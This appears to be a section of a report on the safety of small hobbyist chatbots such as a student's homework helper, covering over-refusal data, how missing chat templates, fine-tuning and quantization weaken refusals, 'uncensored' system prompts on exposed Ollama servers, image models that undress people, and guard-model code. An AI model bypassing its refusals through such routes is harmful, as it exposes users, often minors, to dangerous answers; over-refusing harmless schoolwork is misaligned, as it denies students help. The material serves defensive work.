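Across all 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it produced harmful text for toxic ones (r = −0.032), so a builder can't judge a model's safety by how often it refuses. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still produced harmful text for more than one in ten toxic prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts also matter for a homework helper, because a student writing about the Holocaust or contraception needs an answer.

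Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from one family behave alike across sizes and generations, and they attribute this to the developer's later training. The DeepSeek row supports this explanation. DeepSeek built that model by further training a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, yet it behaves very differently from the Qwen model in the first row.

Size matters among very small models. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and found harmful answers to 47.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 31.7% at 1.7 billion, 16.4% at 4 billion and 18.3% at 8 billion. The two larger models ran in a four-bit version and the two smaller ones at 16 bits, so size was not the only difference between them. The improvement stops at about 4 billion parameters, so size matters most in the range that a hobbyist with an old laptop is choosing from. Most of the models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit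 were larger than that, which may be why they saw so little effect of size.

The same experiment tested each Qwen3 model with its written-out reasoning switched off and on. Turning it on raised the rate of harmful answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the increase for the largest model could be due to chance. When harmful material in the reasoning was also counted, the increase was 5.2 to 13.4 points. A tool that displays the reasoning therefore exposes visitors to more harmful material than the answers alone would.

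Three large commercial models, accessed through their companies' paid interfaces, gave harmful answers to 3.4% to 5.5% of the SORRY-Bench requests. The rate was 5.7% to 19.3% for small instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, and 53.6% to 58.2% for two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. So the homework helper may lack the outer safety layers and also use a model that is less likely to refuse harmful requests.

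### The chat template

A chat model receives the conversation as one text, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The arrangement of these markers is called a chat template, and each model family has its own. In the homework helper, the company that runs the model applies the template. A beginner who loads a model in a notebook can easily skip the template or copy one from another model, and the chatbot will often still seem to work.

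A model's refusals can depend on the markers in a chat template. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples in which a model with extra safety training, STAR-1, refused harmful prompts in the normal format but complied when the template was missing. These examples were selected, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that a model may learn during training to link refusing with the boundary between the user's turn and its own. In that paper's experiments, further training on harmless replies weakened refusals faster when the replies were in chat format, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

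People can also deliberately remove refusal training from an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models altered this way are in circulation.

### Does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals?

A builder might fine-tune a small model on worked maths problems to make it a better tutor. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this result, along with later findings that training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, also weakened the safety of a Llama 2 chat model,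 and that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage.

Fraser's group, at the National Research Council Canada, then tested how repeatable the effect was. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly with all safety-related questions taken out, and made 150 fine-tuned versions in total. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose substantially in every case. The size of the rise was less stable: one setup for the Llama model could give a score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random numbers used in training and in generating answers. (The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pages of the base versions. If those are what the group used, the models had less refusal training to lose.)

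In a further experiment, the group trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and the harm scores stayed much lower. This suggests that most of the damage comes from unfamiliar content or style in the training data, and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

A year later, several of the same researchers found more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on school-type tasks and, for each task, picked the version that scored best, as a real builder would. They then asked 1,840 harmful questions and used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled harmful.

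| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k, science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC, multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

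The rate of harmful answers rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but in seven of those by less than two points. The two alarming figures for ARC are at least partly measurement error, because the Qwen models tended to answer everything with a single letter after training on multiple-choice questions, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The benefit of fine-tuning was large. The smallest Llama model went from 9.7% to 35.8% correct on the word problems, while its rate of harmful answers rose by 1.8 points.

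Other, similar tests found worse results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, both in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model whose safety barely changed in the table. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how tests can disagree like this. After training on the word problems, their Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful questions. Harm rates also tended to rise in the first rounds of training and fall later, so a beginner who stops early may end up with the model when it is least safe.

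The 2023 finding is still a warning that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, but it is a poor predictor of what will happen to any particular model. A builder can only find out by asking the model the same harmful questions before and after training and reading some of the answers.

### Does quantization weaken refusals?

Far more beginners use a quantized model than fine-tune one, and the quantization format greatly affects refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 builds of six models of up to about seven billion parameters. GGUF files come in several grades with names such as Q4_K_M, where the number is roughly the bits per parameter. AWQ and GPTQ are four-bit formats used mostly on graphics cards. For each format, the table shows the largest change in refusals, in either direction, found by a judge model.

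| Format | Builds tested | Largest change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

A beginner who tests a quantized model with a few homework questions would not notice a drop in its refusals of harmful requests. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on a more direct count, while the quality of ordinary text stayed level or improved. The largest drop was in the GPTQ build of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, where refusals fell by 68 points while the text quality score rose by 8.

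The reassuring row is Q4_K_M, a very common choice for laptops and the format of many Ollama downloads. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, also found no shift with Q4_K_M in either of the two models tested in that format. (Kadadekar's review still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, so the format is no guarantee.)

With another common four-bit method, Kaya found changes in both directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals) at full precision, but only 34.8% at four bits. The four-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, which measured how often a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun. The rate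 rose from 18.0% to 24.2% when scored by a judge model, and human labelling showed a larger increase. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the original models, as large as the rounding errors from quantization. On average this had almost no effect, while reversing the real errors reversed the change in behavior. So the particular pattern of rounding matters, and the number of bits doesn't predict the result. The format's name may not predict it either. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 23 points, but Kaya's AWQ build of the same model didn't show the shift found in the default four-bit version. The two studies used different prompts and apparently different software to make the files.

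Kaya also found that eight-bit versions, which are nearly identical to the original models, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts without changing the overall rate. Someone checking a file from a stranger therefore can't prove anything by trying two or three harmful questions on each version. The comparison needs a hundred or more questions, which few hobbyists will run.

### Does a tool for a few friends need all this?

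A student could fairly object that these controls exist because commercial chatbots have so many users. Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), while the homework helper may have thirty.

A student's homework helper used by one class would give far fewer harmful answers than a service used by millions, even if its answers were much less safe. Suppose one answer in a million does real harm. If 700 million people each send one message a week, they would get about 700 harmful answers a week. At the same rate, a class of thirty that sends 600 messages a week would get one about every 32 years. If the homework helper's answers were a thousand times more likely to do harm, the class would get one roughly every twelve days, and a teacher in the room might hear about it.

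Some controls are also of little use at this scale. Large companies use filters and abuse review partly to stop people who want help with a crime. A filter on one small tool, such as the homework helper, does almost nothing to stop them, because they can download gpt-oss-20b and run it without any filter. Among friends, reading everyone's logs would be more intrusive than helpful, and age checks are unnecessary because the builder already knows how old everyone is.

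But the objection is about the total number of harmful answers, while the risk to the girl asking about the school dance depends on the quality of the one answer she gets and on whether anyone notices. Having few users improves neither, and the small tool is still worse for her. Nearly everyone who uses a homework helper is a minor, whereas minors are only part of ChatGPT's audience, so the age protections that the builder leaves out are the ones its users need most.

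A tool built for a narrow purpose and a few friends can have wider uses and more users than its builder intended. Only two sentences in the homework helper's system prompt keep it to homework, and the model behind it can discuss almost anything. If the tool is on a public Space, anyone with the address can use it. Hugging Face also gains tens of thousands of these small tools a month, and many of them presumably run on the same few popular models and so have the same weaknesses. If a thousand builders' tools each give the same bad answer once, the builders will probably never learn that they have a problem in common, whereas a company that saw all thousand conversations could fix it once.

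The student is right that a chatbot can go without filters, a notice to visitors and a way to report bad answers if it runs on a laptop or behind a sign-in and its users are adults who know that it is an unsupervised model. The case for leaving these out is much weaker once the link is public or the users are children, even if few people visit.

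## What have audits of deployed tools found?

The most thorough audit of tools on Hugging Face examined image generators and found that almost none had a filter. Large scans of Ollama servers covered text models, but they recorded how people had set up the servers, not how the models answered. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of text-generation Spaces or student projects, so the evidence about a tool like the homework helper is mostly indirect.

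### Image tools on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The study concerns non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. It describes separate tests of the Spaces' code, the models behind them, and what visitors ask for.

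For the first test, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative categories on 25 June 2026. They reviewed only those that output images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter that Senator Margaret Hassan sent to Hugging Face as a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The language model GLM-5.2 read each Space's source code and judged whether the builder had added any moderation.

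Only 3% of the Spaces, or about 15, checked their output. None checked the visitor's prompt or uploaded picture. The few that had a filter typically used one that comes with Stable Diffusion, an image model. The filter flags sexually explicit pictures, and the Space then shows an error message instead.

The 3% covers only filters in a Space's own code. If a Space sends its requests to another company, that company may apply a filter that doesn't appear in the Space's code. GLM-5.2 may also have misread some of the code, and Bouchaud and Semenzin give no error rate for this step. But even if it missed two filters for every one it found, the share would be only 9%.

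The sample leaves out private and gated Spaces and provides little evidence about obscure ones, which include most student projects. Obscure Spaces are unlikely to do much better, since their builders have less reason to spend time on them.

Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves refused harmful requests, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to undress that person. Seven complied, without any tricks to get around refusals. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*.

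The senator's letter and the press describe this as a test of nine Spaces, but the report describes prompting the models themselves. Testing the Spaces would probably have given similar results, because they had so few filters. Nine popular models are a small sample, and the result doesn't show how often less popular ones comply.

### What visitors asked for

For the third test, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and spent a week recording what people typed into them. The Spaces returned a generic error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

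| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Requests to undress or sexualize the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualize someone. A recognizable person, such as a celebrity, was involved in 3.6% of requests. The rest involved people who were not famous, though the researchers could not tell how many were real rather than AI-generated.

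Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual content. That argument is fair when the comparison is with Spaces that do advertise it, but weaker for image editors in general. Visitors may have reworded their requests and tried again after an error message, and removing duplicates would not catch every new wording. To protect visitors' privacy, the group also recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so the 790 sexual requests could have come from hundreds of people or from a few dozen persistent ones.

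The high share probably also reflects who looks for such tools. People whose requests ChatGPT refuses have a reason to try a stranger's Space, while someone who wants to remove a background from an image can do it almost anywhere. If so, an unfiltered tool may attract people whose requests filtered tools refuse, even if its title is innocent.

### How a private Ollama server becomes public

Suppose the student runs the homework helper on a laptop with Ollama and wants a friend to use it. According to Ollama's documentation, the program listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, so it accepts requests only from the same computer. Changing one setting, `OLLAMA_HOST`, opens it to other machines.

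*Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company Cyera about a flaw in Ollama, states the opposite. But NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the entry for the same flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, agrees with Ollama's documentation. The confusion may come from Docker, a program-packaging system that many people use to put Ollama on a server. A program inside a Docker package usually has to listen more widely to be reachable.

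The effect of the student's change to the setting depends on where Ollama is running. At home, the router will usually still block strangers. A rented cloud server often has a public address and nothing to block outside connections, so anyone who finds the address can use the model. Ollama has no built-in password for its server. Users have asked for one since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), and Ollama's developers have told them to put a separate program in front of the server.

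### The SentinelOne and Censys scan

The security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for such servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that China had a little over 30% of them.

About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to do something, such as search a folder or run code. Many ordinary chat models support tool calling, but they can't use it until someone connects them to software that carries out their requests. The 48% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of hosts that could act on their owners' systems, and the true share could be far lower. SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most serious risk, because a stranger who can prompt such a model may be able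 to reach the owner's files. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* went further than the figure supports, reporting that roughly half of the hosts could execute code.

The scan also found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safety training. The true number could be higher, because SentinelLABS could see only the prompts that servers revealed in their responses, and it counted only standard templates. The count could miss owners who wrote their own "uncensored" prompts. It could also miss owners who downloaded a model after someone else had removed its refusal training, since that model needs no special prompt.

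The most common format was Q4_K_M, on 48% of hosts. This is mildly reassuring, because Q4_K_M was one of the formats that barely changed refusals in Kadadekar's tests. But SentinelLABS considers the format's popularity a risk, because a flaw in how models in that format handle certain text could affect a large share of the servers at once.

### How many are open at the same time?

SentinelLABS saw 175,108 hosts at least once over 293 days, but far fewer were open at any one time. It saw 36% of the hosts exactly once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

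Changes of internet address can also inflate the total. Many home internet providers periodically give customers a new address, and a scan that identifies hosts by address will count the same computer again. A laptop that was reachable from the internet all year and changed address every week would appear as 52 hosts.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned daily for open servers over 362 days and found 152,137 addresses in total. They recorded about 4.8 million combinations of an address and a day, which works out to about 13,000 open servers on an average day, less than a tenth of the total.

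Single counts by other researchers are similar in size. Censys identified 10,600 servers with high confidence in *Ollama Drama*. LeakIX found 12,269 in February 2026. The blogger insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found over 25,000 in April 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

| Source | Period | Servers in total | Servers at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
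| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | not given |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 | about 13,000 on an average day |
| Censys | around September 2025 | not given | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | not given | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | not given | over 25,000 |

The blogger compares the April figure with the 1,139 servers that Cisco's security researchers found through Shodan in September 2025, and concludes that exposure has grown rapidly, even allowing for improvements in Shodan. Most of this 22-fold increase probably came from better detection, since other scans in the table were already finding about ten times as many servers as Cisco did in 2025. A doubling between 2025 and April 2026 is more plausible.

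Even the lower counts may include servers that nobody uses as a chatbot. More than half of the hosts in an initial Censys count were on one Amazon network, and Censys thought some of these might be decoys that Amazon had set up to study attacks.

### Are these hobbyists' servers?

Researchers disagree about who runs the servers. LeakIX says they are cloud deployments, not hobbyists' home computers, because the networks with the most exposed servers belong to hosting companies such as Amazon and Hetzner. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on the kind of network that home internet providers run, but when the same data was grouped differently, only 32% fell in the telecom and residential category. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts.

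A server with a cloud address may still belong to a hobbyist, since a student can rent a small one for a few euros a month. As insecurestack points out, an outsider can't tell whether a rented server running Llama 3.2 is a student's side project or handles a company's customer data.

The choice of models is weak evidence of what the servers are for. In insecurestack's sample of 254 servers in the European Union, the three most common models included a three-billion-parameter version of Llama and SmolLM2, which has 135 million parameters. A business would have little use for a chatbot as small as SmolLM2, so many of these servers are probably tests. Between 8% and 12% of the sample had a model loaded in memory when insecurestack checked. But some servers used formats meant for expensive data-centre hardware, which few students can afford.

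### What exposure costs the builder

Most obviously, strangers can use the model while the owner pays for the electricity or rented server. They can use it for spam or phishing text, and SentinelLABS warns that attackers could also route harmful traffic through a compromised home machine so the traffic appears to come from an ordinary household.

Strangers can also change the server. Ollama requires no password for commands that delete models, download new ones or create models with a new system prompt. The blogger behind insecurestack tested deletion on a private server and found that it works. For a homework helper, this could matter more than the electricity bill, because a stranger could replace the model with one that has different instructions, and students would see the same page as before.

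Ollama servers could also leak data through a flaw that Cyera made public on 5 May 2026. The flaw (CVE-2026-7482), in the part of Ollama that loads model files, let a stranger copy parts of the server's working memory without a password. According to NVD, the leaked data could include system prompts, other users' conversations and keys for other services. A builder who kept a Hugging Face "write" token on the server could therefore lose control of every Space in the account, and a stranger could read the girl's question about losing weight.

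Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet, more than ten times the number insecurestack had counted a month earlier. Cyera's advisory doesn't explain how it got the figure, which may be a cumulative total like the one from SentinelLABS. The figure also covers all exposed servers, whether or not they were vulnerable. Ollama had fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, which *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates to 25 February, ten weeks before the advisory. Servers that had updated by May were safe from this flaw.

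Many Ollama servers probably had not been updated. Xu and colleagues looked at five flaws in Ollama and found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an outdated version later upgraded. This count misses servers that changed address before upgrading, so the true rates are somewhat higher. In February 2026, LeakIX still found about 1,000 servers, or 8% of its total, with a flaw from 2024 that can give an attacker full control. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Macs and Windows computers, but on Linux, which most rented servers use, the owner has to run the installer again, so a server set up for a class project and then forgotten stays outdated.

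### Chatbots that researchers saw in use

The closest thing to an audit of small text tools is an investigation by the security company UpGuard (2025). In March 2025, UpGuard found about 400 servers open to the internet that were running llama.cpp, the program many hobbyists use for GGUF files. On 117 of them, a debugging page showed the text that users had sent to the model. llama.cpp's developers advise against turning this page on for a public tool.

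Most of the 117 servers were not really in use. Fifty showed a stock test question about physics, and 44 showed nothing. A handful of others had test material such as public documents or prompts for making quizzes. Only three had the long prompts that suggest regular use, and all three were chatbots for sexual roleplay. Each ran a different model with at least 70 billion parameters, so they were probably separate projects, and their owners had much better hardware than a student's laptop.

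UpGuard recorded the prompts on the two busier servers once a minute for 24 hours and found 952 different messages in 108 roleplay scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved sexual content about fictional children. UpGuard did not send any messages, so it could not test what the chatbots would refuse. It also could not tell how many people were using them.

This is the best-documented case of harm from small text deployments, and it has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Anyone who knew where to look could read very private messages from the chatbots' users. The reports do not identify anyone who suffered further harm.

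Documented cases of home-made chatbots giving users dangerous advice are hard to find, though a dedicated search might turn up some. Finding none would be only weak evidence that such cases don't happen. Incidents usually become public through a complaint, a lawsuit or a journalist, and a tool with thirty users rarely attracts any of these.

### What this says about text tools

The finding about missing filters probably applies to text Spaces too. Builders make them on the same platform, often with the same Gradio library, and the usual setup doesn't include a filter. The share with filters could even be below 3%, because standard chatbot code has no equivalent of the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

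A missing filter is likely to do less damage in a text tool, though, because most instruction-tuned chat models have some refusal training. Seven of nine image models complied with a plainly harmful request, whereas the small Qwen and Llama models that Latif and colleagues tested gave harmful help in response to 5.7% to 19.3% of requests. The requests were very different, so the comparison is rough. A chatbot built on a base model, or on a model modified to stop refusing, would behave more like the image models.

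The 73% figure for sexual requests should not be applied to text tools, because an image editor can turn a photograph of a classmate into a sexual picture and a homework helper can do nothing comparable. UpGuard's three roleplay chatbots suggest there is demand for sexual text too, but their owners had set them up for that purpose. A class chatbot whose address only thirty students know may never receive a sexual request.

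The server scans show how easily a tool meant for one person becomes available to everyone, and how slowly owners fix known flaws. They don't show whether the models gave harmful answers, because the researchers didn't ask them anything. They also don't cover Spaces, where Hugging Face runs the server, so a builder can't expose it in this way.

An audit of text Spaces would be feasible. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026) describes a system that automatically tests whether an image-editing Space will undress people. The system relies on a route that Gradio adds to apps by default so that other programs can use them. The homework helper has this route at `/respond`. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending at the time, 83% used Gradio.

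For text, researchers could send the same questions to a Space and directly to the model behind it. The difference between the answers would show how much the builder's system prompt and filters contribute. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) mapped the platform's more than one million Spaces and found that most don't declare which model they use, so finding the right ones would take some work.

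Judging the answers would be harder than judging images. Free software can detect nudity and compare faces, but deciding whether a reply about dieting is dangerous for a fourteen-year-old takes a careful written standard and people to check the AI judge. The test would also use up the builders' allowances, so the researchers would need to ask permission first or pay for the requests.

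## Which safeguards can a non-specialist add, and how well do they work?

The builder of the homework helper can add most of the missing controls in an afternoon. The table lists the quickest first. The last two need almost no code, but they need the builder's attention for as long as the tool is online.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Space or class password | strangers and their scripts | anything the class types | one setting |
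| Menu of tasks in place of a text box | off-topic requests | wrong answers on the topic | a redesign, and students can't ask their own questions |
| Fuller system prompt | accidental drift into other subjects | persistent visitors | a few dozen extra tokens per message |
| Caps on length and rate | very long pasted prompts, scripts that drain the allowance | one short harmful question | about six lines |
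| Guard model on questions and answers | many plainly harmful messages | subtle ones, and more in some languages | about 20 lines, a second model, about a second per message |
| Report address or button | bad answers that would otherwise recur unseen | answers that no visitor recognizes as bad | one line, then reading time |
| Log of flags without the text | noticing a filter that fires constantly or never | the reason for each flag | one line and a notice to visitors |

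### Safeguards that need no second model

Restricting access gives the most protection for the least work. If a Space is private, only its builder can open it, or the organization's members if it belongs to an organization. For a class without Hugging Face accounts, the builder can set a shared password by adding an `auth` setting to the Gradio launch line. The password belongs in the Space's secrets, next to the token. Restricting access doesn't protect people who are allowed in, such as the girl in the class who asked how to lose ten kilos before the school dance.

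A model may not follow a system prompt's instruction to stick to homework, but a program can enforce that limit. For example, the page could replace the text box with a menu of this week's topics and a button that generates practice questions. Visitors then couldn't type off-topic requests, but they also couldn't ask for help with a particular homework question, so this design suits a quiz maker better than a homework helper.

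For the helper, a fuller system prompt is more realistic. It could add: "If a student mentions dieting, self-harm, abuse or danger, give no instructions. Kindly suggest talking to an adult they trust." The model will probably follow this instruction when it answers the girl's question, which is direct and sincere.

The program already caps replies at 1,000 tokens. Two more lines of code can cut visitors' messages off at 2,000 characters and send the model only the last ten messages, which also makes long chats cheaper. A counter that blocks messages after the first 200 each hour limits the bill a script can run up, though the script can still use up the quota and lock the class out. Separate limits for each student would require separate sign-ins.

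### How a guard model works

A guard model labels text instead of answering it, based on a policy, which is a written list of what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's guard models, whose policy has nine categories, including violence, sexual content, personal information, and suicide and self-harm. The program puts the policy and the visitor's message into one prompt, and the guard model replies with a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category.

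*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that the guard's label is only a signal, and the application controls what happens next. It can block the answer, replace it with a prepared reply, or let it through and save it for someone to review. With Qwen3Guard, the builder also chooses whether the "controversial" label counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The wording of the policy matters for the girl's question. Qwen3Guard's self-harm category covers content that encourages self-harm or dangerous activities, or details how to do them, and a question about a crash diet may or may not count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model from the same family as the homework helper's model, applies a policy that the builder writes. These lines add it to the program:

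```python
guard = InferenceClient("openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b")
POLICY = """You check text from a homework chatbot for teenagers.
BLOCK: encouragement of or instructions for self-harm, crash diets,
violence or crime; requests for these; sexual content; threats.
ALLOW: everything else, including schoolwork about these subjects.
Reply with one word: BLOCK or ALLOW."""
SORRY = ("I can't help with that here. If it's homework, try rewording it. "
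         "If you're worried about yourself or a friend, talk to an adult you trust.")

def blocked(text):
    check = guard.chat_completion(
        [{"role": "system", "content": POLICY},
         {"role": "user", "content": text}], max_tokens=1000)
    return (check.choices[0].message.content or "").strip().upper() != "ALLOW"

def guarded(message, history):
    if blocked(message):
        return SORRY
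    answer = respond(message, history)
    return SORRY if blocked(f"Question: {message}\nAnswer: {answer}") else answer
```

The builder then places the old last line below this code and changes `respond` in it to `guarded`. If the guard returns anything other than "ALLOW", including nothing, the visitor gets the prepared reply. The guard will occasionally fail to give a verdict. In *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), gpt-oss-safeguard gave no verdict on about nine of 1,400 requests.

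The program also checks the answer, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, a question asks how toxic a pesticide is, and after several paragraphs the answer turns into instructions for making it. Many chatbots normally show words as the model produces them, so checking the whole answer first would cause a noticeable wait. The homework helper shows only finished answers, so the second check adds just its own running time.

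Each check took about half a second in Waibl and colleagues' test, and the 1,400 checks cost $0.11 in total. A class that sends 600 messages a week would need 1,200 checks, one for each message and one for each answer. These would cost about ten cents, or somewhat more because answers are longer than the requests in the test.

On a laptop, the main cost is memory. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, measured 0.94 GB for the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4.9 GB for the eight-billion one. Both took about 0.17 seconds per check on a data-centre graphics card, so a laptop would be slower. (The paper says that these models ran at 16 bits, but eight billion parameters would then need 16 GB. The figures fit four-bit files better.)

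*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it doesn't use a second model. It detects harmful requests from the numbers that the chat model computes while processing them. It adds almost no delay, and its accuracy is close to that of the best guard models. But the builder needs about a thousand labelled examples and access to the chat model's internals, so the method doesn't suit a Space that calls a hosted model.

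### How accurate are they?

Waibl and colleagues, who don't sell guard models, compared 33 systems for moderating text and detecting attacks. Their test of visitors' requests used 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The table shows results for three open-weight guards. The memory row uses the formula from the section on building a tool, and the policy row comes from *TRACE* (2026), another comparison of guards.

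| | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alibaba | OpenAI | Meta |
| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 20 billion | 12 billion |
| Memory at four bits | 0.3 GB | 10 GB | 6 GB |
| Languages | 119 | not given | not given |
| Builder can define categories | no | yes | no |
| Harmful requests caught | 92.7% strict, 80.6% loose | 89.0% | 70.4% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.7% strict | 0.0% | 2.0% |
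| Delay per check | 0.19 s | 0.51 s | 0.29 s |

The smallest guard caught the most in strict mode, which helps people with older laptops. Its delay isn't comparable with the others' because it ran on the researchers' own data-centre card, while the other two ran over the internet. For the homework helper, gpt-oss-safeguard still looks like the better choice, since it can apply a rule about crash diets. A builder with a smaller machine could try the three-billion-parameter guard in *Shieldstral* (2026), which also accepts a written policy. In its developers' own tests, it matched gpt-oss-safeguard overall but did slightly worse on unfamiliar policies.

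Instead of adding a guard, a builder can ask the chatbot's own model whether a message is harmful. When Waibl and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, the model caught 61.9% of harmful requests and gave no verdict on about a fifth of the whole test set.

The false-alarm figures in the table are probably too optimistic for a school. With only 300 harmless requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and the researchers deliberately left out borderline requests. In *Exstill* (2026), which comes from a team with a competing guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The rate can be tiny on ordinary schoolwork. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives an average below 0.1% for the larger Llama Guard 3 on maths, coding, science and general questions. A history class studying chemical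 attacks in the First World War could therefore see false alarms every day, even though a maths class may never see one.

Some apparent false alarms reflect disagreement about what should be flagged. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its guard's false alarms were messages about violence or poisoning that a reasonable person might also have flagged.

Published scores can mislead in other ways. Most papers report F1, which combines the share of harmful messages that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its smallest model an average F1 of 88.1 on English prompts, ahead of an older guard, WildGuard, at 85.8. But the model has two modes, and that average uses whichever scored better on each test. A builder has to pick one mode in advance, and with either mode the average is about 84.7, slightly below WildGuard's.

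The small Llama Guard 3 model scored highest in Shahin and Alsmadi's test, at 76%. The test used only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) tested the same model on a mix of safe and unsafe text. It was right 51% of the time in English, about as often as random guessing would be.

### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful messages, misses 10, and flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 31% of its 288 flags are correct.

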